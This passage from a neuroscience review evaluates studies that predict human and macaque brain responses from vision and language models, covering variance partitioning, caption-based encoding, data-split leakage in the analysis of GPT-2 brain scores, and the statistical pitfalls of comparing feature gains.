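The formula works because adding *M*, *V* and *L* counts each unique part once, each part shared by only two sets twice, and the part shared by all three sets three times. Subtracting 2*T* leaves the part shared by all three minus the unique parts, so the formula adds the unique parts back.

The team also ran the analysis in the other direction, predicting macaque responses from human ones and the two models. As percentages of the variance that the three sets explain together, the results were:

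| Which sets explain it | Human high-level cortex | Macaque IT |
|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 18.4 | 11.8 |
| Language only | 14.6 | about 0 |
| The other species only | about 0 | about 0 |
| The other species and vision | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| The other species and language | 12.1 | 25.4 |
| Vision and language | about 0 | 13.1 |
| All three | 46.6 | 38.2 |

The macaque recordings share 67% of the explained variance in human cortex with at least one of the models. In the remaining third, vision contributes slightly more than language. Conwell and colleagues reason that language should contribute more than vision there if it were responsible for the difference between the species. They conclude that the overlap between language models and visual cortex comes mostly from the statistics of natural images.

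An analysis of human cortex with only the vision and language features would have attributed to language 26.7% that vision could not explain (14.6 + 12.1 in the table). But the macaque recordings account for nearly half of that. Language features can evidently improve the predictions of a good vision network because the network misses something visual, so their unique contribution doesn't measure how much language has affected the brain.

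### How far the monkey razor cuts

Captions can be used to predict brain responses well even in an animal that has never used language, so good prediction in humans is not enough to show that language affected their responses.

Conwell and colleagues go further and say that an effect found in both species cannot be due to language. This is too strong if it means that language has no influence on the human scores, because similar scores can have different causes. Macaque IT might score well because of what the animals see, while human cortex might score well partly for that reason and partly because naming things has sharpened some of the same groupings. The categories we name often follow visible differences, such as those between animals and furniture, so this influence would be very hard to detect by comparing average scores.

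The 14.6% that only language explains in human cortex also needs an explanation, especially since the corresponding figure in macaques is about zero. Language features contributed most in areas towards the front and side of visual cortex, particularly the extrastriate body area, where Wang, Kay and colleagues had found an advantage for CLIP. Conwell and colleagues say that some of what this area represents, such as how bodies and objects relate to one another, may be unique to humans.

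However, the macaque and human data differed in ways that make the contrast between 14.6% and zero less informative. The team predicted human responses from only 394 macaque recording sites, but predicted macaque responses from almost 30,000 human voxels. Something that macaque IT represents but those 394 sites missed would therefore count as uniquely human. The animals had also seen far fewer kinds of scene than the volunteers, and they only had to keep their eyes on a point while the volunteers did a memory task. The evidence from stroke patients, which concerns differences between people, is still a separate reason to suspect that language has some influence.

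Two smaller studies point in different directions. In *What language sees is what vision tells*, Marson, Ciapparelli and Marelli (2025) compared word2vec with recordings from the two macaques in the THINGS ventral stream dataset. Word2vec is an older model that represents each word as 300 numbers, learned from the words that appear near it. It received only the name of the object in each picture. They conclude that the way people use words carries some of the perceptual structure in the animals' visual areas. Because nobody had described the pictures, this is better evidence for shared regularities than a result with captions would be, although someone still had to recognise each object to name it.

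*When Vision Learns to Speak*, an October 2026 conference abstract by Wen, Wang and colleagues, compares responses to the same natural images in humans, recorded with fMRI, and macaques, recorded with electrodes. CLIP predicted human responses better than the vision-only model MoCo did, but MoCo did better for macaques. Human responses also tracked how objects can serve as tools, while macaque responses tracked low-level visual statistics. CLIP's advantage in humans was smaller for animate things and absent in face-selective cortex. Wen and colleagues conclude that language and action retuned human visual cortex during evolution.

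Conwell and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, with vision-language models tying with vision-only networks in humans and falling slightly behind in macaques. Their photographs were everyday scenes, many with people and animals, and Wen and colleagues found the smallest difference for pictures of that kind. The two studies' data may therefore not conflict much. But CLIP also learned from far more pictures than MoCo, and many of those probably showed tools in use. Unlike laboratory macaques, the volunteers have handled tools all their lives, so the difference could come from humans' visual experience and tool use rather than from language. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so we can't judge how large the difference is.

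### What captions leave out

Captions rarely mention where the edges are, how bright a surface is or exactly where an object stands. One would expect this to matter most in early visual cortex, and Saha, Chadha and Khosla (2024), in *Modeling the Human Visual System*, mapped where it does. They predicted responses in four NSD volunteers from:

- a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects;
- a network trained directly on brain responses;
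- captions of the whole photograph;
- a grid of captions, made by dividing the photograph into 64 squares and having a computer describe each one.

The correlations below are relative to the noise ceiling. The last three rows refer to the high-level parts of the brain's three visual streams.

| Region | Object-trained | Brain-trained | Whole caption | Caption grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, ventral part | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
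| V4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Ventral stream | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Dorsal stream | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Lateral stream | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Predictions from a caption of the whole scene miss more than half of the achievable correlation in V1 but little or none of it in high-level cortex. Saha and colleagues divide visual cortex into three zones based on individual voxels. Vision networks are the best predictors in the early areas. The caption grid is best in the middle zone, which they take to represent the meaning of particular parts of a scene. Whole captions are best in the areas furthest along the visual streams, which they interpret as sensitive to the meaning of the whole scene.

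The boundaries of these zones are less certain than the general trend. Saha and colleagues used plain ridge regression for whole captions but a more flexible method for everything else. That method runs the photograph through another ResNet-50 to set how the features are shifted and scaled for each voxel, so the caption grid's score of 0.72 in V1 depends partly on the image. The same trends appeared with simpler methods, but were much weaker. The embeddings in the table also come from CLIP's text encoder, which was trained to match text with pictures. In high-level cortex, the columns differ by only a few hundredths, which is weak evidence that a zone responds only to overall meaning.

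Even high-level cortex retains information that captions lack. Doerig and colleagues trained networks to output caption embeddings from images, and these networks matched the brain better than the embeddings did. Because the networks start from pixels, they can keep visual information that no caption mentions, such as an object's position, while also learning the structure of the captions.

Captions preserve much of what people use, on average, to judge how similar photographs are. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to arrange 100 NSD photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. In another session, the same people arranged 100 captions of those photographs. Averaged over everyone, the two sets of distances had a rank correlation of 0.781. The correlation between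 one person's photograph distances and another person's caption distances was only 0.161, so the agreement mainly reflects what people's judgements have in common after averaging removes their individual differences.

Both arrangements also predicted the similarity patterns in the brains of the eight NSD volunteers, with peak correlations of 0.363 for photographs and 0.353 for captions. The caption arrangement still predicted these patterns when Simkova and colleagues used only people who had not yet seen the photographs. These people may well have imagined the scenes as they read, which would add some visual structure to their arrangements. The set of photographs also makes agreement more likely, because its designers chose the 100 to differ as much as possible in the meaning of their captions. A set of 100 kitchen photographs would be a harder test, because the captions would be very similar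 and the visual details would matter more.

Each arrangement predicted little that the other did not, at most 2.5% of the variance for captions and 3.7% for photographs, and neither contribution was significant after correction for the number of places tested. The arrangements differed more clearly in how well networks fitted them. The caption-trained image network fitted people's arrangements of photographs better than MPNet's embeddings did, but had no such advantage for their arrangements of captions. People seem to compare photographs using visual details that they can't use when comparing sentences.

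Captions also don't account for the beginning of the response. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp every few milliseconds, though it locates the source poorly. In ten people who viewed THINGS photographs, features from an object-recognition network predicted the EEG best about 110 milliseconds after a photograph appeared. Language-model features of written descriptions predicted it best at about 365 milliseconds, though that peak is uncertain and could be as early as 185. The two sets together predicted the responses better than either alone. The vision features made their largest separate contribution at 90 milliseconds, over the back of the head, and the language features made theirs at around 365, further forward and to the sides.

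Full descriptions helped more than object names, as in the fMRI work. Nouns and adjectives each improved on the vision network, but verbs did not, perhaps because most THINGS photographs show a single object and little action. Descriptions assigned to the wrong photographs gave no improvement.

The late peak does not appear in the macaque data. Conwell and colleagues followed IT activity in two animals for half a second and found that the scores of vision-only and text-only models rose and fell almost exactly together. The human brain may put a picture into words, or connect it with other knowledge, after the first visual response. Or EEG may pick up activity from regions well beyond visual cortex, where a late response to meaning would be unsurprising, while the macaque electrodes recorded only from IT. In that case, the language features would predict what people think about a picture after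 seeing it.

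## What do language models share with the brain's response to language?

Researchers in this field more often use text-only language models to predict brain responses to language than to photographs. The comparison is more direct with language because the person and the model receive the same words, whereas someone must first describe a photograph in text for the model. Early scores were very high, and some researchers took them as evidence that the brain, like a language model, works by predicting the next word. A re-analysis published in 2026 attributed much of the best-known study's success to how it split its data and to simple features such as a sentence's position in a passage.

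### High scores and a link to next-word prediction

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models on three existing datasets. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, later re-analysed the same recordings and give their details:

| | Passages (Pereira) | Single sentences (Fedorenko) | Stories (Blank) |
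|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Read a passage one sentence at a time | Read a sentence one word at a time | Listen to a story |
| Recording | fMRI | Electrodes on the brain's surface | fMRI |
| People | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Data points | 627 sentences | 416 words | 1,317 scans |

Both teams looked only at language areas, which they identified by their stronger response to sentences than to strings of made-up words.

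The best model overall was GPT-2 XL, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. It accounted for all of the explainable variance in the passage data. Unidirectional models like GPT-2 XL, which process each word using only the words before it, scored higher than bidirectional models such as BERT, which also use the words after it.

Schrimpf and colleagues also measured how well each model predicts the next word in ordinary text. The measure is perplexity, which for a text of *N* words is

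exp[ −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>* ]

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Models with lower perplexity tended to have higher brain scores. From this, Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the human brain understands language.

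More surprisingly, untrained models with random weights also scored well. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* that training raised scores in the 2021 study by only about 50% on average. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the models' architecture alone might make their computations more like the brain's.

### How shuffled splits leak information

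Brain responses close together in time are similar partly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus, a property known as autocorrelation. Schrimpf and colleagues chose their test data at random, so a sentence could be in the test data while its neighbours in the same passage were in the training data.

Suppose a voxel's average response is 0, and its responses to the first, third and fourth sentences of a passage are 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1. A good guess for its response to the second sentence is about 1.1, regardless of that sentence's content. A regression on a language model's activations can make the same prediction if the other three sentences are in its training data, because neighbouring sentences share a topic and some of the preceding text, so the model's activations for them are similar. A contiguous split prevents this by putting the whole passage in the test data.

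To find out how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built features that track only time. For *n* sentences, they started with a table of *n* rows and *n* columns, in which each sentence has a 1 in its own column and zeros elsewhere. They then blurred the table within each passage, so that the second sentence might also have 0.6 in the columns of the first and third. Sentences from different passages have no nonzero columns in common. If a whole passage is in the test data, its columns contain only zeros in the training data, so the regression has no data to fit their weights and the score is zero.

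With shuffled splits, these features predicted brain responses about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets, and GPT-2 XL was never significantly better. The result was the same whether the model's activations came from the last word of a sentence or were averaged or summed over its words, and it also held with ridge regression.

Two models can have similar scores because they predict different things equally well, so the team also measured the overlap. If *R*²<sub>LM</sub> is what the language model explains alone, *R*²<sub>S</sub> what the simple features explain alone, and *R*²<sub>both</sub> what they explain together, the share of the language model's success that the simple features can also account for is

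1 − (*R*²<sub>both</sub> − *R*²<sub>S</sub>) / *R*²<sub>LM</sub>

For example, if the language model explains 0.10, the simple features explain 0.09 and both together explain 0.11, the language model adds 0.02 to the simple features. The other 0.08 of its 0.10 is also explained by the simple features, so the share is 80%. For the time-tracking features, the share was over 80% in the passages, over 50% in the single sentences and nearly 100% in the stories.

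Some of what the time-tracking features predict is probably a response to language, as Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge, because sentences in the same passage are about the same thing. But with shuffled splits, we can't tell which part of this overlap is real and which is an artefact.

### What remained with contiguous splits

When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentences or stories, GPT-2 XL's scores fell but stayed significantly above zero. So the model predicts something about how language areas respond to new text. The comparisons between models, on which the 2021 conclusions depended, mostly did not hold up.

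The link with next-word prediction is the most important of these. It was still significant across all 36 models the team had in common with Schrimpf and colleagues. But two of those models are static word vectors, which give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. They are bad at predicting the next word and also have low brain scores. Two outliers like these can produce a correlation even if the other models show no trend, and when the team left them out, the correlation was no longer significant in any dataset.

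Unidirectional models also lost their lead over bidirectional models. Part of that lead had come from taking activations only at the last word of each sentence, which puts bidirectional models at a disadvantage in the passage data. Even with contiguous splits, 51% of the pairwise comparisons significantly favoured a unidirectional model when this method was used, compared with fewer than 10% when activations were averaged or added. The ranking of the language models was consistent between datasets with shuffled splits, but not with contiguous ones.

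The choice of split also changed which layers of GPT-2 XL best predicted brain responses. In the passage data, these were the early and late layers with shuffled splits and the middle layers with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores had correlations between −0.60 and −0.86. Subtracting a constant therefore can't correct the results of a study that used shuffled splits, because shuffling changes how the layers rank as well as raising their scores.

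### Position, word rate and single words

Contiguous splits don't remove every simple explanation. Hadidi and colleagues built a second set of features from the position of each sentence or word within its passage, sentence or story, and the number of words each data point covers. For the single sentences, each data point is one word, so only position applies.

These features did as well as GPT-2 XL on the single sentences and the stories. On the passages they only matched static word vectors, but when combined with GloVe, a widely used set of such vectors, they explained over 85% of what GPT-2 XL explains. Position and word rate alone explained over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explains in the single sentences and nearly 100% in the stories. Adding GPT-2 XL to these simple features significantly improved predictions for only 3.4% of voxels in the passage data, 4.7% of electrodes in the single-sentence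 data and none of the regions in the story data. Three other language models gave similar results.

The untrained version of GPT-2 XL added nothing. Position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of what it explained in every dataset. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) had already explained in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* how a network with random weights comes to contain this information. The GELU function in the network's first layer lets positive values through nearly unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Values that average zero going in therefore average more than zero coming out, so every word contributes a small positive amount, and the sum of the activations over a sentence grows with the number of words.

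GPT-2's activations also encode each word's position in the text, because the model adds a vector to each word that depends only on that position. In an untrained model these vectors are random, but each position has the same vector in every passage, so sentences at the same place in different passages end up with similar activations. An untrained model's success at predicting brain responses is therefore no evidence that its architecture computes as the brain does.

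The result is harder to interpret for trained models. The calculation attributes all the variance that the simple features share with GPT-2 XL to the simple features, though it can't really be assigned to either. Position may also be a proxy for the process of understanding the sentence. In the single-sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the sentence's meaning, and a feature that counts words will predict that rise whatever its cause. In the stories, position mainly captures a drift in the signal near the beginning of each story.

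GPT-2 XL was also at some disadvantage. Each of its layers has 1,600 activations, and with a few hundred data points even ridge regression may overfit them, while a handful of simple features is much less likely to be overfit. The percentages for the stories are especially unstable, because GPT-2 XL explains so little of the responses to them that the calculation divides by a number close to zero. So the re-analysis shows that these three datasets can't provide good evidence that GPT-2 XL predicts the responses by tracking anything more than position and word rate, but it doesn't prove that tracking these two features is the only reason it predicts them.

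### How far the criticism reaches

Samuel Nastase, who mostly studies brain responses to long stories, reviewed a preprint of the re-analysis in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025). He agrees that shuffled splits undermine core results of the 2021 study but worries that readers will apply this criticism to the whole field. A check of well-known papers by several groups found that they had used contiguous splits or a separate test story. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have also controlled for word rate.

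The published version of the re-analysis supports this. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one. Of the eight studies they identified as using shuffled splits, though, only one clearly said so, which makes the problem hard for readers to spot.

Nastase also argues that the three datasets are unusual. They are small and consist mostly of short passages or isolated sentences, which may understate how well a language model can predict brain responses. The choice of brain areas could matter too. A region that responds strongly to every sentence will pass the test for a language area, but an encoding model needs responses that differ between sentences. Regions selected this way might be unusually easy to predict from position and word rate, and Hadidi and colleagues now list this among the limits of their study.

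The most serious objection is that larger studies have found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores that disappeared in the re-analysis. Nastase cites work by Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King, who found it in fMRI scans of 100 people and in recordings of the brain's magnetic fields from 95. Hadidi and colleagues call the evidence from other datasets mixed but leaning positive. They point out that Caucheteux and King also saw brain scores and next-word prediction eventually diverge as training went on.

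Pasquiou and colleagues ran one of the better-controlled tests and didn't find a reliable link between perplexity and brain scores. They scanned 51 people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* and held out whole runs of about ten minutes for testing. They also trained their own small models, with up to four layers, on the same text so that the models differed less in other ways. Adding layers improved both perplexity and brain scores, but the two weren't consistently related across types of model or over the course of training. LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward, had worse perplexity than GPT-2 on average but better brain scores. BERT predicted brain responses better than GPT-2 throughout the language areas, which is also evidence against a special role for unidirectional models.

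In one study, untrained models still predicted brain activity better than chance, with average correlations of up to about 0.06 in the most responsive voxels. Random word vectors did as well as any untrained network, probably because common words such as "the" occur in both the training and the test runs. If each word has its own fixed vector, even a random one, the regression can learn the typical response to that word and use it again. Training the models added 0.03 to the correlation for LSTMs and about 0.045 for GPT-2 and BERT. These gains were largest in much the same parts of the brain for all three, which is harder to explain by features of any one architecture.

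### Prediction or generally useful features

Even a reliable link between next-word prediction and brain scores would not show that the brain predicts words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, propose that the link could instead come from features that models and the brain share. To predict the next word well, a model has to pick up grammar, topic, word meaning and much else. These features are useful for almost any language task, and the brain probably needs many of them too, whatever it does with language. On this account, training on next-word prediction is just one good way for a model to learn them.

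To test the idea, they collected 97 representations, or sets of features, from the layers of language models and translation models, from word vectors, and from programs that label things like parts of speech. They used each set to predict fMRI responses from five people who had listened to about five hours of stories. How well a set predicted these responses (its brain score) correlated at 0.847 with how well it predicted the next word, so they did replicate the link.

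Antonello and Huth then measured how general each representation is. For each one, a small linear network compressed standard word vectors to 20 numbers, keeping the information needed to reconstruct that representation. Other linear networks used those 20 numbers to predict each of the other representations. For every target, they compared the representations in pairs. If one predicted the target more accurately than the other for 75% of the test items, it scored 0.75/0.25, or 3, for that comparison. They averaged each representation's scores over all comparisons and targets to measure how much information it contains that helps predict other representations.

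This measure had a correlation of 0.864 with the brain score, which is not significantly different from the figure for next-word prediction. A deliberately absurd alternative, how well each representation predicts the features of an English-to-German translation model, had a correlation of 0.780, although nobody in the scanner spoke fluent German. Inferring purpose from correlation could therefore also lead to the conclusion that the brain understands English by translating it into German.

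The generality measure is also correlational, and Antonello and Huth don't claim that it proves their account. The 97 representations include static word vectors and simple labelling programs as well as language models. Some of the high correlations may come from differences between these groups, as happened in the re-analysis of the 2021 data.

Their second test avoids this problem by comparing layers of the same model. In GPT-2, the information that predicts the next word becomes more accessible towards the last layer. If the brain represents predictions of the next word, the last layer should explain variance in at least some voxels that earlier layers do not. But brain scores peaked 60% to 80% of the way through the model and then fell steeply. In the 12-layer version, the ninth layer explained some variance that the last layer did not, but the last layer explained no significant variance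 beyond the ninth anywhere in the cortex.

Defenders of prediction can reply that the brain may predict ideas or kinds of word instead of exact words, so GPT-2's last layer is the wrong place to look. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but ask for a version precise enough that a test could disprove it. As more direct evidence of prediction, other researchers have reported that brain activity contains some information about a word before the word begins. Antonello and Huth answer that this information could be a by-product, because features that describe the current sentence well also contain some information about what comes next. They don't count any of this as evidence against predictive processing in the brain. They claim only that encoding models don't currently support it, and their case for that claim is strong.

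### Word meaning and sentence structure

Kauf and colleagues (2024) investigated which features language models share with the brain by altering the sentences they gave GPT-2 XL and checking how well the model still predicted brain responses to the originals. One version kept only function words, such as "the" and "of", which preserve some of the grammar but little of the meaning. They concluded that the match with language areas comes mainly from the meanings of words and much less from syntax.

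Kauf and colleagues used the Pereira passages with shuffled splits in that study, which was the one that openly said so. They shuffled so that the training data would cover as many topics as possible. Hadidi and colleagues reply that the dataset has several passages on each topic, so researchers can hold out whole passages and still train on others about the same topic.

Hadidi and colleagues then repeated the comparison with contiguous splits. They used GloVe to represent word meaning. To represent syntax, they replaced the content words of each sentence with random ones of the same grammatical type, made 100 such sentences, and averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over them. The average mostly keeps the structure the sentences share. Position and word rate covered about 55% of what GloVe explained and over 80% of what the syntax features explained. GloVe improved on position and word rate in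 7.6% of voxels, and the syntax features did so in almost none. Word meaning still does better than syntax, but both overlap so much with simpler features that the team considers this dataset unsuitable for separating them.

Paraphrases are another way to separate meaning from form. *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* tested this on three datasets, including Pereira's, by generating 70 paraphrases of each sentence and averaging a language model's features over them. With five or fewer paraphrases, the average predicted responses in the language areas less well than the original sentence did. With more, it did as well and sometimes better. Paraphrases that added what a reader might assume, such as maple syrup for a sentence about having a pancake, predicted the responses better than the original sentence.

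The study takes this as a sign that language areas represent meaning in a rich, abstract form. Good predictions evidently don't require the exact wording. But the comparison with the original sentence may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the features came from the second-to-last layer, and Antonello and Huth found that brain scores drop sharply in late layers. Averaging over many paraphrases may partly compensate for a poor choice of layer.

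Content words alone, such as "boy" and "pancakes", predicted brain responses less well than whole sentences, so something beyond a list of concepts helps. This doesn't show that the model and the brain share a representation of who did what to whom. Testing that requires sentence pairs such as "the nurse thanked the pilot" and "the pilot thanked the nurse", which have the same content words, length, topic and grammar, and differ only in who did the thanking and who was thanked.

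*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) tested whether a model has to learn from language to match brain responses to it. Using responses to 243 of the Pereira sentences, it compared models trained on text with three that have a similar architecture but learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The protein models scored at most 0.03 after division by the noise ceiling, while the weakest text-trained model scored 0.23.

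This rules out the idea that any large trained network would work. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because a protein model's vocabulary consists of amino acids, so it may barely be able to tell one English word from another. A model trained on shuffled text, or on a language the volunteers don't know but with the same vocabulary of word pieces, would be a closer control. Parra also doesn't say whether each passage stayed within one of the five test sets.

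Parra also found that removing word-position information from the text-trained models lowered their scores by up to 0.4, and interprets this as evidence that sentence structure matters. But the re-analysis showed that position alone predicts responses in this dataset, so a model without that information would be expected to score lower even if the brain's response to structure played no part.

### Responses to concept words

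Language areas might also share something with models that have learned from pictures, since people learn many words by seeing what they refer to. For another part of the Pereira data, volunteers saw 180 words, such as "bird" and "emotion", and thought about what each one means. Each word appeared in sentences in one session, beside pictures in another, and in a cloud of related words in a third.

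Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, used RSA to compare these responses with six vision-language models and four text-only ones. When people saw pictures and the vision-language models received them too, those models matched the brain better than their text-only counterparts, in both language areas and visual areas. But they had an obvious advantage, because the text-only models received just the word. The team therefore repeated the comparison without giving the pictures to any model. The table shows how five of the six vision-language models did against a text-only counterpart. It leaves out CLIP, which had no such counterpart in the study:

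| Models compared | People read sentences | People saw pictures, model did too | People saw pictures, model got only the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT and BERT | Better | Better | Better |
| LXMERT and BERT | Better | Better | Better |
| IDEFICS2 and Mistral | Not better | Better | Better |
| LLaVA and Llama 3 | Not better | Better | Worse in visual areas |
| ALIGN and BERT | Not better | Better | Worse |

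VisualBERT and LXMERT, older models that combine words with the objects detected in a picture, match the brain better than BERT even without a useful picture. This suggests that training with images changed how they represent words. The result doesn't hold for vision-language models in general, since CLIP, ALIGN, VisualBERT and LLaVA all lost a large part of their match when tested without pictures. The models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so training with images may not be the only reason some match the brain better than others.

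The correlations for sentences were small, at most 0.10, and in language areas GloVe did about as well as several much larger models. The comparison may favor GloVe, because the experiment's designers used GloVe vectors to choose the 180 words. An earlier study by two members of the same team found that text-only models did better than vision-language ones when people read nouns without a sentence or picture. Context may prompt people to think about how a thing looks.

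Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, found no clear benefit from training with images when models were given only text. Vision-language models then matched the brain about as well as the language models they were built from. Giving the vision-language models pictures along with the text improved the match, especially in a region on the underside of the brain next to high-level visual cortex.

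They mainly asked where in the brain language models best predict responses. For each voxel, they correlated the responses to the 180 concepts between each pair of formats (sentences, pictures and word clouds) and averaged the three correlations. A voxel scores high on this measure of consistency if it responds most strongly to the same concepts in every format. Across 360 areas of the cortex, the correlation between consistency and how well the models predicted responses was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. It was only 0.17 for pictures, because the models predicted visual areas well even though responses there were not consistent across formats.

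In the region on the underside of the brain, prediction improved with consistency but was almost unrelated to how strongly a voxel responds to language. Ryskina and colleagues suggest that language models capture concepts that the brain represents whether they arrive as words or as pictures. The trend with consistency remained after adjusting for the noise ceiling, so lower noise in consistent voxels does not seem to explain it. A harder problem is that the concept word was on the screen in all three formats, including next to the pictures. A voxel that responds to the printed word "bird" would look just as consistent as one that responds to the idea of a bird, and this region lies close to an area that specialises in recognising written words.

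## If one set of features improves the prediction, has the represented content been identified?

Researchers usually deal with a rival explanation, such as a printed word that stays on the screen, by adding it to the model. They fit a model with one set of features, B, then add another set, A. If the predictions improve, they conclude that the brain area represents something that A contains and B lacks. For example, if adding vision features to a caption embedding improves the predictions, the area would seem to represent visual details that captions leave out. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) uses this method, subtracting the score of one video representation from the score of a joint model to measure the unique contribution of the other.

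The subtraction shows that A helps predict the responses, but the size of the gain also depends on how well B measures its intended content. If B measures that content poorly, A can look important even when the area represents only that content.

### Controlling for a noisy measure

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data for 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, so the two have a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces this to −0.02. But when the only measure of heat is people's ratings of how hot each day felt, and only 40% of the variance in these ratings reflects the temperature, controlling for the ratings still leaves a correlation of 0.33. This spurious correlation was statistically significant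 in 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation.

More data make the mistake more likely, because a large sample makes any leftover association easier to detect. In one of their examples, with weak correlations and equally noisy measures, 30,000 observations produce a false positive 76% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Even when only 20% of each measure's variance is noise, the rate is 25%. This matters for a dataset as large as NSD.

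The same thing can happen in an encoding model. Suppose a voxel responds only to how much food a photograph shows, and that text features and vision features both measure this with independent errors. The joint model's ratio *R*²/(1 − *R*²) is then the sum of the ratios for the two sets. If each set alone explains 0.50 of the voxel's signal, both ratios are 1 and the joint ratio is 2, so the joint model explains 0.67 and vision adds 0.17 to the text score. If better captions raise the text score to 0.80, the ratios are 4 and 1, so the joint model explains 0.83 and vision adds only 0.03.

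The voxel and the vision features are the same in both cases, and the voxel represents only food. Testing on new pictures doesn't expose the mistake, because the vision features do improve the predictions.

### A result that changes sign

Nadolskis and colleagues used real data to show how much this can matter. They kept the brain responses, photographs and vision features fixed and changed only the text. The vision features came from DINOv2, a vision-only network trained without labels, and the text embeddings came from MPNet. They compared COCO captions, which average 10.4 words, with Localized Narratives, transcripts of people describing the same photographs aloud, which average 41.3 words.

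For a text predictor *L* and the vision features *V*, the amount that vision adds is

Δ(*L*) = *r*(*V* + *L*) − *r*(*L*)

where *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by the noise ceiling. These are the results for the first volunteer in place-selective cortex, three areas that respond strongly to scenes:

| Text | Text and vision | Text alone | Added by vision |
|---|---|---|---|
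| One caption | 0.642 | 0.546 | 0.095 |
| Full narrative | 0.641 | 0.557 | 0.084 |
| Four captions | 0.659 | 0.606 | 0.053 |
| First words of the narrative, cut to caption length | 0.625 | 0.409 | 0.216 |
| Full narrative, scrambled | 0.622 | 0.213 | 0.409 |
| Four captions, scrambled | 0.621 | 0.195 | 0.426 |

Vision adds 0.012 more to the prediction from one caption than to the prediction from a narrative, and in the second volunteer the difference is 0.015. But the narratives are also about four times as long. When Nadolskis and colleagues joined four captions together, for an average of 41.7 words, the differences became −0.031 and −0.023, meaning that vision now added less to the captions than to the narratives. The single-caption result is therefore not enough to show that place-selective cortex represents something that narratives describe and captions omit, such as the layout of a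 scene.

To see where this reversal comes from, write *C* for the captions and *N* for the narrative. The difference splits into two parts:

Δ(*C*) − Δ(*N*) = [*r*(*V* + *C*) − *r*(*V* + *N*)] − [*r*(*C*) − *r*(*N*)]

The left-hand bracket compares the joint models, and the right-hand one compares the texts alone. For the first volunteer, the brackets are 0.0008 and −0.0110 with one caption, a difference of 0.0118. With four captions they are 0.0181 and 0.0488, a difference of −0.0307. In both cases, most of the apparent difference in what vision adds comes from a difference in how well the texts alone predict the responses.

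Matching the captions and narratives for length shifted the difference in favour of the captions by 0.030 to 0.050 in all six regions tested, including V1 and V4. The difference changed sign only where the narratives had initially predicted better, in place-selective cortex in both volunteers and in V1 in one.

Length may not be the only cause. Four captions come from four people, who may all mention the most important object, while a narrative comes from one person. Nadolskis and colleagues also cut the narratives to caption length in two ways, keeping either the opening words or a stretch from the middle. The gain from adding vision differed by about 0.02 between these two versions, more than the original difference between captions and narratives.

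Another test used random sets of ten words from each narrative. Averaging the embeddings of eight such sets closed about three quarters of the gap between one set and the full narrative. The average may help because it is less noisy, or because eight sets together cover about 89% of the words in a typical narrative.

### Predictions from scrambled text

Nadolskis and colleagues then replaced the content words in each description with others of the same grammatical type, chosen without regard to the photograph. "A black dog runs under a blue sky" might become "A silver table jumps under a green sea". The text keeps its length and structure but no longer describes the photograph.

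With scrambled text, captions still left less for vision to add than narratives did in face-selective areas. The difference was 0.062 and 0.052 in the two volunteers, compared with 0.040 in both with the original text. A difference at least as large as the original one can therefore arise without content words that match the picture. In place-selective areas, however, narratives again left less for vision to add than captions did, by 0.017 and 0.022. Scrambling also made the text a much worse predictor, so subtracting these numbers from the original ones doesn't isolate the effect of meaning.

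Very simple features of the text predicted brain responses. The number of determiners (words such as "a" and "the") in a narrative predicted responses in place-selective cortex with scores of 0.14 and 0.16, about a quarter of the full embedding's scores. Perhaps people use more determiners when a scene contains more objects, so the count roughly measures how crowded the scene is.

Nadolskis and colleagues limit their conclusions to two people and one pair of networks, and they don't claim that text features capture nothing real in the brain. The reversal in place-selective cortex is less certain than their other results. On the 1,000 photographs that both people saw, the differences shrank to −0.013 and −0.007, and the confidence interval for the second person included zero. Vision features improved the predictions with every text they tried. The study undermines the practice of comparing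 the sizes of such gains and explaining the difference by what the brain represents.

### Features that go together in photographs

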